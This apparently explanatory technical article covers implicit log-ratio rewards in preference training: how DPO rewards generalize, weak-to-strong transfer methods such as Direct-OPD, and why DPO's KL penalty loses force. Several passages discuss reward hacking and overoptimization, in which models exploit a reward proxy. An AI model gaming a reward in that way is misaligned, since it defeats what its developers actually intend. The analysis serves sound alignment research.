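ArmoRM was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a log-ratio. A fair test must train both kinds of reward model from the same language model on the same preferences. An explicit reward model adds a layer that converts the language model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. An implicit one is trained with the DPO loss and scores an answer by the log-ratio of its likelihood under the trained model to its likelihood under the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues had left open how well DPO would generalize to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward.

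Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training dataset, accuracy on the held-out pairs was nearly equal, at 76.7% for implicit rewards and 76.6% for explicit ones. On the other datasets, it was 63.5% for implicit rewards and 66.3% for explicit ones. The explicit reward was more accurate in about half of the individual comparisons on held-out pairs and in over 90% of those on other datasets. The implicit reward's largest deficit was 7 points.

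The five other datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. To change the prompts, they trained Gemma-2B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. Then they kept the prompts the same and had a different model write the answers. The implicit reward did worse in both tests.

A few points of accuracy can matter when the ranking produces training data. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, which raised its length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two more rounds on new answers raised it to 13.9% when an explicit reward model chose the preferred answers, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

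### Why the wording matters

The two kinds of reward generalize differently, which is odd because they differ only in how they turn the model's output into a score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested several explanations and concluded that implicit rewards depend too heavily on the particular tokens in an answer.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank answers well even if it remains very unlikely to write a correct one. This counts against the rival explanation that an implicit reward model has a harder task, because raising a correct answer's reward also means raising the probability of writing it, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognizing one. Suppose a model's correct answers to some problem have a combined probability of one in a trillion. If training triples the probability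 of each, their log-ratios all become 1.1 nats, while those of wrong answers stay at almost exactly zero. The log-ratio then ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, although the model would still need over 300 billion attempts, on average, to write a correct answer. In general, correct answers can lead by m nats even if their probability grows by no more than a factor of eᵐ.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training on 1,000 small networks, Pythia-1B could not write a single valid route, but its implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward (98.0%).

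Razin and colleagues' own explanation starts from what one training step does to an answer outside the training pair. To keep the mathematics manageable, they hold the model's internal representations of text fixed and train only the last layer. For an explicit reward model, the new answer's reward then changes in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{+} - h_{-} \rangle$$

where the three h's are the representations of the new answer, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The reward rises if the new answer's representation lines up better with that of the preferred answer than with that of the rejected one. Since these representations largely encode meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred answer should gain too.

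For an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. In this invented example, people prefer "yes" to "no", and training raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1:

| Answer | Before training | After training | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | 0.757 | +0.41 |
| no | 0.10 | 0.020 | −1.59 |
| sure | 0.30 | 0.167 | −0.59 |
| never | 0.10 | 0.056 | −0.59 |

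The implicit reward ranks "yes" above "no" but cannot separate "sure" from "never". "Sure" has become less likely because it competes with "yes" for probability. Razin and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with single-token answers, accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared as answers in training stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank the same pairs correctly if its representations separate agreement from disagreement.

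With longer answers, the ranking can reverse. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer agreement with a statement, using a handful of fixed replies such as "A truthful reply is yes". Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked those replies perfectly. On reworded replies, the explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones fell to 2%. This is an extreme case because the replies are artificially uniform. However, the researchers trained the whole network here, so the effect doesn't depend on holding the representations fixed.

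They then trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary preference data. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French and Spanish. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same answers, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | The same answers in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
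| Chat | The same answers in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | Maths, RewardBench | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Maths, RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | Code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| Maths, RewardMATH | Maths, same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths, RewardMATH | Maths, RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Maths, RewardMATH | Chat | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Maths, RewardMATH | Code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

The chat results support the theory less directly than Razin and colleagues suggest. The implicit rewards were worse on every reworded test, but they were already 10.6 points behind the explicit rewards on the original answers. Translation into French lowered the explicit rewards' accuracy more (10.7 points against 3.0). Razin and colleagues reply that even the original test answers are new wordings of familiar content. The drop on maths is stronger evidence. Implicit rewards scored 97.2% on one set of maths problems and 51.5%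 on another, while explicit rewards stayed near 99%, though the two sets may differ in more than wording.

When the subject changed as well, implicit rewards often did better than explicit ones, particularly on code. Neither paper has a good explanation for this, and the evidence conflicts. Lin and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B on the chat dataset that Razin and colleagues used. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover maths and code, the implicit reward then scored 71.7% and the explicit one 83.0%. After training on a different chat dataset, the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit one 62.0%. The amount of training data may matter, since Razin and colleagues used only 2,000 chat examples and Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000.

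Razin and colleagues tested two other explanations for the explicit reward's advantage over the implicit one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both failed. The first was that an implicit reward uses the model's internal state at every token, whereas an explicit one normally uses only the last. However, an explicit reward that averaged over all tokens kept its advantage. The second was the denominator model, but removing it from the implicit reward didn't close the gap either. Choosing a better denominator, as Xu and colleagues advise, is therefore unlikely to remove the dependence on wording, which comes from how the numerator model learns.

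### Matched errors

Contrastive decoding helped only when the weaker model had the same faults as the stronger one, but worse, and the same condition should apply to ranking. Suppose the numerator model overrates repetitive text by 1 nat and the denominator model overrates it by 3. The log-ratio then penalizes repetition by 2 nats. A different denominator model could be just as poor overall but rate repetition correctly and underrate technical terms by 3 nats. The log-ratio would then reward repetition by 1 nat and technical terms by 3, whether or not they belong in the answer.

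Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) tested this condition on image generators in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step. At each step, their method computes the predictions of a good model and a bad one, then moves past the good prediction, away from the bad one. This pushes the image towards a higher log-ratio, much as contrastive decoding does with text.

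To control the errors, the researchers damaged a well-trained model in two ways: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and noise added to the input. A lightly damaged copy served as the good model and a heavily damaged one as the bad model. The undamaged model had an FID of 2.56. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Damage to good model | Damage to bad model | Good model alone | Bad model alone | Best result with both |
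|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | More dropout | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 |
| Noise | More noise | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 |
| Dropout | Noise | 4.98 | 9.73 | 4.98 |
| Noise | Dropout | 3.96 | 15.00 | 3.96 |

Subtracting the bad model fully repaired the good model when both had the same kind of damage. When the damage differed, subtraction never helped, and the best setting was to ignore the bad model. The last pair has a much wider quality gap than the second (11 points versus 6), so a wide gap did not make up for mismatched errors.

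Natural weaknesses gave similar results. Using a smaller model with a sixteenth of the training as the bad model lowered the score of an undamaged generator from 2.56 to 1.34. Reducing only the training gave 1.51, and reducing only the size gave 2.13. Training the bad model on less data didn't help, nor did artificially damaging a copy of the real generator, presumably because the real generator has different kinds of faults. When the good model stored its parameters at reduced precision, a copy at even lower precision was useless as a bad model. This is harder to explain, because the copy should have had the same fault in a stronger form. Matched errors may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

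*In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) calls the condition "compatible errors" and proposes making the bad model by turning on dropout in the good model during generation. This resembles the artificial damage that Karras and colleagues found useless on a real generator.

Karras and colleagues also explain why a small gap between the models is risky. Separately trained models differ in their random starting values and the order of their training data as well as in quality, and the difference in quality has to outweigh the other differences. The same reasoning fits the near-random rankings that Xu and colleagues got from language models with similar scores. However, the image experiments measured generation, and no one has yet run the same controlled test on text rankings.

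### Choosing a pair and a comparison

Two stages in the training of one model are the safest pair for ranking text, since they are likely to share most of their errors. They normally share a tokenizer too, so the log-ratio compares probabilities of the same tokens. Models with different tokenizers can each score a whole text, but the difference between their scores no longer divides neatly into token scores, and it also reflects details such as how each model marks the end of an answer. The text can come from a model in another family, as it did when two Mistral models labelled Llama's answers.

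The ratio ranks text correctly only if the difference between the two training stages comes from the quality being ranked. A general benchmark cannot establish this, as the SFT model's near-random safety rankings show. A small labelled sample from the intended subject is a better check. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so it is easy to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. The sample should include paraphrases, because an implicit reward can rank familiar wording perfectly and still get almost everything else wrong.

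Both models must also give the text a non-negligible probability, because small errors in very low probabilities distort the log-ratio. None of these ranking studies varied this directly, so the requirement rests on that argument. Meeting it does not guarantee a correct rank, since a plain paraphrase can be reasonably probable under both models and still be ranked wrongly.

These accuracies apply only when comparing answers to the same prompt, where the unknown constant in the implicit reward cancels. The answers should also be of similar length, because the log-ratio tends to change with length even when quality does not.

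## How can a small pair of models improve a larger one?

Training a larger model on preferences or with reinforcement learning takes more compute, largely because the model has to generate many answers during training. Developers can instead tune a small model and apply the resulting change to a large one. They measure the change as the log-ratio of the likelihoods that the tuned and untuned small models assign to the same text. The tuned small model can be much worse than the large one, as long as the large one would benefit from the same change. Researchers describe this as weak-to-strong generalization, a term that Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for a strong model that learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms the weaker model.

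### The assumption behind the transfer

These methods assume that tuning would change the large model in roughly the way it changed the small one. If p is the tuned small model, q the untuned small model and a the large model, the improved large model π is

$$\pi(y) \propto a(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

This is the best policy for a log-ratio reward under a KL penalty, with the large model as the anchor. An α of 1 applies the small model's change at its original strength, and a lower α amplifies it. In this invented example, the models are choosing how to begin solving an equation:

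| Next token | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio | Large | Large × ratio | New large model, α = 1 | New large model, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| expand | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| guess | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Tuning doubled the small model's probability of "factor". Doubling the large model's 0.60 gives 1.20, and dividing that by 1.60, the sum of the three products, gives a probability of 0.75. If the large model had imitated the tuned small model instead, its probability of "factor" would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.20.

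Xie and colleagues point out that when α is 1, the same product equals p × (a/q), the tuned small model's probability multiplied by the ratio of the large untuned model's probability to the small untuned model's. For "factor", this is 0.20 × 0.60/0.10, or 1.20 again. In this form, the method closely resembles contrastive decoding, since both amplify the difference between a large model and a small one.

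For whole answers, the assumption holds exactly in the ideal case where both models have reached the best policy for the same reward with the same KL coefficient β. The models' log-ratios to their own starting points would then differ only by a constant for each prompt, so both log-ratios would rank the answers to a prompt identically.

Even then, the assumption can fail for single tokens, because a token's log-ratio depends on how well the model can continue from it. In the earlier example of a hard question, the small model starts with a 20% chance of success, and β is 0.5. If a step lowers that chance to 5%, tuning makes the step 0.58 times as likely. Suppose a larger model succeeds 60% of the time overall but 90% of the time after the same step, perhaps because the step begins a method that the small model usually cannot finish. Tuning the larger model directly would make the step 1.40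 times as likely, so the small pair's log-ratio has the wrong sign for the larger model. Over a whole correct answer, higher log-ratios on later tokens make up for this, but a method that scores each token alone ignores them.

### Steering the large model as it writes

The earliest of these methods left the large model's parameters unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues proposed emulated fine-tuning in 2023, and Liu, Han and colleagues proposed the closely related proxy-tuning in 2024. Both methods run all three models at every position and sample the next token from the product formula. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that proxy-tuning rivalled ordinary fine-tuning on various benchmarks. But the models must share a vocabulary, and the decoder needs the large model's token probabilities, which are often unavailable for commercial models.

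Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, removed both requirements in 2024. Their decoder keeps W partial answers and repeats these steps:

1. The large model continues each partial answer in K different ways, by ordinary sampling, for L tokens.
2. The two small models score each of the resulting W × K texts by its total log-ratio so far.
3. The decoder keeps the W texts with the highest scores and discards the rest.

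When all W answers are complete, the decoder returns the one with the highest log-ratio. The small models only need text as input, so they can use a different tokenizer from the large model, and the large model only has to produce samples.

The method uses no explicit KL penalty because every chunk is an ordinary sample from the large model. Picking the best of 16 samples can move a distribution by at most 1.84 nats of KL divergence. But if W is 1, K is 16 and L is 5, a 1,000-token answer involves 200 such choices, so the total could in principle reach about 370 nats. Zhou and colleagues warn that short chunks and many candidates can lead to overoptimization.

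One of their experiments seems to show this. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on preferences from a "gold" reward model, used the small pair to steer larger models in writing summaries, and scored the results with the gold model. When they kept only one partial summary at a time, raising the number of continuations from 4 to 16 lowered the gold score from 0.15 to −0.20 for GPT-2 XL and from 1.50 to 1.35 for Llama-2-7B. Keeping eight partial summaries with two continuations each required the same amount of sampling as one with 16, but raised the scores to 1.01 and 1.65. The log-ratio of an unfinished summary is evidently an imperfect guide to the finished one, and keeping more partial summaries compensates for that. For positive film reviews, where single words matter more, one partial text with 16 continuations worked about as well as any other combination.

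For AlpacaEval 2, Zhou and colleagues reused two existing models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-7B-beta and the SFT model from which its developers had made it. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length:

| Large model | Alone (%) | With weak-to-strong search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 27.2 |
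| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | 20.1 |

Zephyr's win rate was only about 10%, so the gains on the stronger models cannot come from moving them closer to Zephyr's overall level. Emulated fine-tuning and simply choosing among finished answers mostly gave results between those of the small and large models. All these models are now old, but *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scoring rule to guide a Monte Carlo tree search.

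The drawback is that every answer requires extra computation. When W and K are both 4, the large model generates about 16 times as much text as the final answer contains.

### Moving the change into the large model's parameters

Training the large model once avoids this repeated cost. Zhu and colleagues train it on a fixed set of answers so that its log-ratio to its own starting point matches the small pair's log-ratio. For an answer y with |y| tokens, the loss is

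$$\frac{1}{|y|}\left[\gamma \log\frac{\pi(y)}{a(y)} - \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]^2$$

The coefficient γ controls the size of the change, as α does in the product formula. Setting γ to 1 gives the large model the same change as the small one, and lower values amplify that change. The data need no preference labels because the small pair determines how far and in which direction each answer's probability should move. Training worked even on a dataset of answers that people had rejected.

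The loss leaves out the normalizing sum. In the equation example with γ at 1, the large model's target probabilities would be 1.20, 0.31 and 0.09. No model can match these because they add up to 1.60, so training can only approximate them. This may matter little with long answers, because a dataset contains only a tiny share of the answers a model could give.

Zhu and colleagues tuned Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with DPO and transferred the change to Qwen2-7B-Instruct:

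| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Small model after DPO | 8.9 | 4.0 |
| Large model | 30.7 | 39.7 |
| Large model after DPO on the same dataset | 32.1 | 39.3 |
| Large model after weak-to-strong preference optimization | 47.0 | 49.6 |

The transfer helped the large model far more than DPO did, and Zhu and colleagues leave the reason open. Amplifying the small pair's log-ratio may be part of the reason, because they got better results with γ below 1. In a separate dialogue experiment they used 0.1, which sets the large model's target log-ratio at ten times the small pair's. Another result suggests that a model can be too small to benefit from what it has learned. DPO did not improve the score of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but transferring the change DPO made to that model still raised the large model's ArenaHard score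 to 45.0.

The size of the improvement depended heavily on the kind of tuning. When the small pair was the base and instruct versions of Qwen2-1.5B, the transfer raised the 7B base model's ArenaHard score only from 7.7 to 9.3. Much of the difference between a base model and an instruct model is probably knowledge of good answers, which a log-ratio from a much smaller model conveys poorly.

A later comparison failed to reproduce the gains. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), weak-to-strong preference optimization lowered the length-corrected AlpacaEval score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 32.3% to 18.6% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28.1% to 17.3%. The comparison used different models, including small ones with 3 billion parameters, and the paper promotes a rival method. A poorly chosen γ could also explain some of the drop. Still, the method is not yet dependable, since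 it gained 16 points in one laboratory's tests and lost 14 in another's.

The rival method, contrastive weak-to-strong generalization, uses the small pair to write answers for training the large model. It generates them by contrastive decoding, scoring each token by log p − c log q, where p is the tuned small model's probability for the token and q is the untuned one's, and keeping the usual plausibility mask. Values of c between 0.5 and 0.7 worked best. The large model first learns to imitate these answers. It is then trained with DPO, using the small pair's answer as the preferred one and its own answer to the same prompt as the rejected one.

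With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the large model, the ArenaHard score rose from 40.1% to 57.8% after imitation and to 61.2% after DPO. Imitating ordinary samples from the tuned small model gave only 40.7%, so nearly all the gain from the imitation stage came from subtracting the untuned small model's likelihood. But the small model was no longer clearly weaker than the large one, since the 3B model scored 44.3% after its own DPO training, above the 7B model's original 40.1%. The gains also shrank as the size gap between the models grew.

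This method departs from the product formula because it doesn't use the large model's probabilities to write the training text. The large model copies whatever the small pair writes, including factual errors, and the DPO stage assumes without checking that the small pair's answer is better. Still, the damage to general ability was small in the paper's tests. On GSM8K, for instance, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 80.2%.

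### Direct on-policy distillation

In direct on-policy distillation (Direct-OPD), from July 2026, a large model trains on its own answers, scored by a tuned small model and its untuned version, so it doesn't have to copy a small model's text. The large model maximizes the average log-ratio of the tuned small model's likelihood to the untuned one's, minus α times its own KL divergence from its starting point. Feng and colleagues apply this to small models that have learned mathematics through reinforcement learning, and call the log-ratio the teacher's policy shift.

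In the ideal version, a token's reward would include the log-ratios of all the tokens after it. Direct-OPD instead gives each token only its own log-ratio. This is the next-token version of the optimum, so it can misjudge steps that the small model handles badly and the large one handles well. In exchange, the signal is immediate and less noisy. One update works like this:

1. The student writes four answers to each problem, normally stopping at 2,048 tokens even if an answer is unfinished.
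2. At every position, the program takes the student's 16 most probable next tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.
3. Both small models read the same text, and the program computes the log-ratio of each of the 16 tokens.
4. The student's parameters move in the direction below, while the KL penalty pulls the student back towards its starting point.

$$\sum_{v \in S} \bar\pi(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\;\nabla \log \pi(v)$$

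Here S is the set of 16 candidates, π̄ gives their rescaled probabilities, and ∇ log π(v) is the change in parameters that makes token v more likely. In the equation example, the weights would be +0.42 for "factor", +0.06 for "expand" and −0.08 for "guess". Using all the candidates gives a steadier signal than the simpler method of updating only the token the student wrote, because it averages over what the student might have written at that position.

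Restricting the sum to the student's top candidates also protects against tokens like "NetMessage", which have enormous log-ratios but that no competent model would produce. Even if one reached the top 16, its tiny probability would give it almost no weight. But if the 16 log-ratios are negative on average, the update moves some probability to tokens outside the set, which the small pair has not scored. This matters only where the 16 tokens leave out a noticeable share of the student's probability.

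Since the two small checkpoints don't reveal the scale of the original reward, Feng and colleagues adjust α after every batch according to the sign of the average reward r̄:

$$\alpha_{\text{next}} = \alpha\,\bigl(1 + 0.01\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar r)\bigr)$$

At 1% per update, α takes about 160 of the 300 training steps to move from one end of its range (0.5 to 2.5) to the other. An ordinary adaptive penalty is adjusted to keep the KL divergence near a set target, whereas this one gets stronger whenever the student's reward is positive.

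Tightening the penalty when the student succeeds looks odd, but a short calculation explains it. Over the full vocabulary, the average log-ratio on the student's samples is a difference between two KL divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

A positive average therefore means the student is closer to the tuned small model than to the untuned one, and an average of zero means it is equally far from both. Getting ever closer to the tuned small model is not a sensible goal for a student that is already better than either. Feng and colleagues want the log-ratio to rank the student's options at each position without pulling the student towards the tuned one overall.

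### What Direct-OPD achieved

The main small pair was R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which researchers had made from it by reinforcement learning. These are the accuracies in percent on two years of the AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (untuned small model) | 28.5 | 24.0 |
| JustRL-1.5B (tuned small model) | 51.3 | 37.5 |
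| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B after Direct-OPD | 58.3 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 40.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B after Direct-OPD | 63.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-4B after Direct-OPD | 77.6 | 68.8 |

The results for R1-Distill-7B are the clearest evidence that the log-ratio contains information the tuned model's own probabilities don't. Ordinary on-policy distillation from JustRL-1.5B lowered the 7B model's AIME 2024 accuracy from 56.7% to roughly 50%, close to the teacher's 51.3%. Direct-OPD used the same teacher, with the teacher's starting checkpoint as the only new information, and raised accuracy from 56.7% to 63.1%.

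The method also worked with another pair with different training data, Nemotron-1.5B and QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B, which raised Qwen3-1.7B to 59.0% and R1-Distill-7B from 56.3% to 61.2% on AIME 2024. QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B itself scored 72.5%, higher than either model it helped train, so this result doesn't show a weak model improving a stronger one. Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with the JustRL pair and then with the QuestA pair, and report that the gains accumulated.

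Imitating the tuned small model doesn't explain the students' improvement. Feng and colleagues measured how many of each student's top candidate tokens were also top candidates for the tuned small model. The overlap grew for R1-Distill-7B, which comes from the same family as the small pair, but stayed lower for the Qwen3 students, which still improved.

Training Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. That figure excludes the compute used to make the small pair, which is most of the total. In a fuller comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took 5,120 GPU-hours for R1-Distill-1.5B and 10,240 for R1-Distill-7B, so training the small model and transferring the change takes about half as much compute as training the 7B model directly. This approach also gave better results on AIME 2025 for the same elapsed time, provided that the small model had trained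 for at least 600 steps. After 300 steps, its log-ratio was still a weaker signal. Reusing one small pair for several large models saves more compute.

In that comparison, the reinforcement learning that produced the small models used no KL penalty, although the theory behind the implicit reward assumes one. The log-ratio therefore cannot be exactly the original reward divided by a coefficient. The method still worked, which suggests that the log-ratio's direction only needs to be roughly correct.

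### When a higher reward stops helping

Feng and colleagues compared fixed values of α and found that a higher average log-ratio, the reward the student trains on, did not consistently mean a better student. For one combination of small pair and student, the run with the higher reward had the worse validation accuracy. For another, the reward tracked the best validation curve. The best α also varied between combinations, so a value that works for one student may not suit another.

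Training on longer answers didn't reliably help either. After 40 steps with α at 1, a student trained on the first 2,000 tokens of its answers averaged 48.8% over the two AIME exams. One trained on the first 6,000 averaged 45.6%, even though it had moved further in the direction that the small pair rewards. Training on only the first 2,000 tokens also changed behaviour far beyond that point. On a fixed set of 64 long answers, the student's likely next tokens had a higher total log-ratio than before across all of the roughly 16,000 positions.

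Feng and colleagues suggest that the small models become unreliable late in an answer. By then their input includes thousands of tokens that another model wrote, to which both may assign low probability, and the log-ratio between them can be large without meaning much. Another possible explanation is that training pushed the student too far. A 6,000-token answer supplies about three times as many scored positions per step, so a shorter run or a stronger penalty might have worked just as well.

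They explain the risk of a low α similarly. If the penalty is too weak, the student can drift into text that both small models give low probability, where small errors distort the log-ratio. A penalty that is too strong prevents the student from following the useful part of the signal. The comparison of α values fits this account, but it doesn't measure the probability the small models gave the student's text, so drift remains a hypothesis about the cause.

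With the adaptive penalty, the average reward moved towards zero after an initial correction, as Feng and colleagues intended. The penalty keeps the student from simply maximizing the reward. But an average near zero doesn't show that the student keeps producing text on which the small models are reliable, since the average difference between their likelihoods can also be near zero on text that neither predicts well.

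### The same transfer between image models

In September 2026, Xie and colleagues tested the product formula on flow models, which turn noise into an image step by step, as diffusion models do. At each step, the model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed of the next move. Their method, AlignGraft, runs a large model and a small pair on the same half-finished image and uses the velocity

$$v_{\text{large}} + w\,(v_{\text{tuned}} - v_{\text{untuned}})$$

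The strength w corresponds to 1/α. Multiplying probabilities becomes adding velocities because all the models add noise to images in the same way during training. The formula is exact for the blurred distributions at a single noise level but approximate over the whole process. The small pair estimates how a half-finished image will turn out if the small model finishes it, but the large model will be the one finishing it. The same mismatch can make a token's log-ratio misleading.

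| Measure and models | Small, tuned | Large, alone | Large, with the small pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, counts and positions (GenEval), Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Predicted human preference (HPS v2.1), Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.336 |
| Predicted human preference (HPS v2.1), Wan video models | 0.278 | 0.229 | 0.284 |

The small and large image models had 2.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the video models had 1.3 and 14 billion. The steered large models scored slightly higher on preference than the tuned small models used to steer them. The developers of the small video pair limited the tuned model's drift by stopping training early, without a KL penalty, so this result is further evidence that the transfer can work when training departs from the theory.

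Xie and colleagues then increased w from 0.5 to 8. Five of the six measures rose and then fell, while the sixth, the score for legible text, levelled off. The preference and GenEval scores peaked at a w of roughly 2 to 4. At higher values, the images showed what each reward favoured. The pair trained on predicted preference produced oversaturated colours, and the pair trained on GenEval placed objects on plain white backgrounds, where they are presumably easy to detect and count.

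These experiments don't test transfer outside shared support, where Xie and colleagues argue that the ratio becomes unconstrained extrapolation by the networks. They combined models only when the models shared a latent space, the compressed form in which these models represent images. The most distant transfer they tried was between FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Krea, two models of equal size from one family, and it recovered 70% of the small pair's gain in predicted preference. Direct-OPD transfers between less similar models, from the R1-Distill pair to Qwen3 students, but its top-16 rule and KL penalty are meant to keep the student near text it would already write.

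## What goes wrong when preference training widens the gap?

DPO trains a policy on fixed pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by widening the gap between their log-ratios to the starting model. The policy generates no answers during training, so the procedure doesn't measure which other answers are becoming more likely.

### A loss that depends only on the margin

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the starting model gives both answers a log-probability of −50. The margin is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, and DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−β × margin)). Training can reach a margin of 30 nats in very different ways:

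| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Margin (nats) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −50 | −50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −35 | −65 | 30 | 0.049 |
| Only rejected falls | −50 | −80 | 30 | 0.049 |
| Both fall | −60 | −90 | 30 | 0.049 |

In the last row, the preferred answer has become 22,000 times less likely, yet the loss is the same as in the second row. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. They argue that it produces the symptoms of reward hacking even though there is no reward model.

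The drop in the preferred answer's probability matters mainly because training changes parameters that the model uses for all its text. The drop hardly matters in itself, since a text with a log-probability of −50 has a probability of 2 × 10⁻²², and nobody would ever have seen the model write it word for word. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens long, its tokens had a typical probability of 37% before training and 30% afterwards. The difference goes to other tokens at the same positions, and those tokens lead to other answers. These may be harmless rewordings or something much worse, and DPO's loss has no term for them.

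Some of the probability taken from a rejected answer goes to whatever the model already favoured, which *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls squeezing. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1% at some position in a rejected answer, and the answer uses the 1% token. If training adjusts the logits directly, a step that lowers this token's log-probability also raises the other two logits, each in proportion to its token's current probability. After one large step, the probabilities are 65.3%, 34.4% and 0.2%. The most likely token has gained probability, but the second has lost some, even though the rejected answer did not use it at that position.

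### Why the KL penalty loses its force

DPO's derivation starts from a KL penalty, but the penalty often fails to limit such drift. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed why. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model puts the difference in reward at log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. With β at 0.1, the best margin is ten times that, 13.9 nats. If everyone prefers the first answer, the difference in reward is infinite. The best policy then never gives the second answer, whatever the value of β, because no finite penalty can outweigh an infinite difference in reward.

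Preference datasets contain many unanimous preferences because each pair gets so few labels. If 80% of the population would prefer one answer in a pair and three people label it, there is a 51% chance that all three choose that answer. If only one person labels it, the recorded preference is always unanimous. With one label per pair, the optimal margin is therefore infinite on every pair, and the margins stay finite only because training ends.

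Conventional reinforcement learning has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it does better in practice because developers regularize the separate reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO removes the reward model and so loses this accidental protection.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets a finite target. Its loss for each pair is proportional to

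$$\left(\text{margin} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

where τ plays the role of β. With τ at 0.1 the target is 5 nats, so IPO would penalize the 30-nat margin in the table. The researchers tested both losses on toy problems with three or four possible answers. When one answer won all its comparisons, DPO drove its probability to 1 at every strength of regularization, whereas IPO stayed close to the starting policy when the regularization was strong. They left tests on language models to later work.

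Even a finite target margin does not determine how high the two probabilities are. Log-probabilities of −60 and −65 meet IPO's 5-nat target just as well as −48 and −53. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection, and an appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives an example. A starting model gives three answers equal probability, but the data compare only the first two. Suppose the first always wins and τ is 0.5. The loss is then lowest when the first answer is 2.72 times as likely as the second. Probabilities of 48.7%, 17.9% and 33.3% satisfy this, but so do 0.73%, 0.27% and 99%, which put nearly all the probability on an answer that nobody has judged. The proof that IPO has a single best policy assumes that the comparisons cover every answer the model could give, which is impossible for text.

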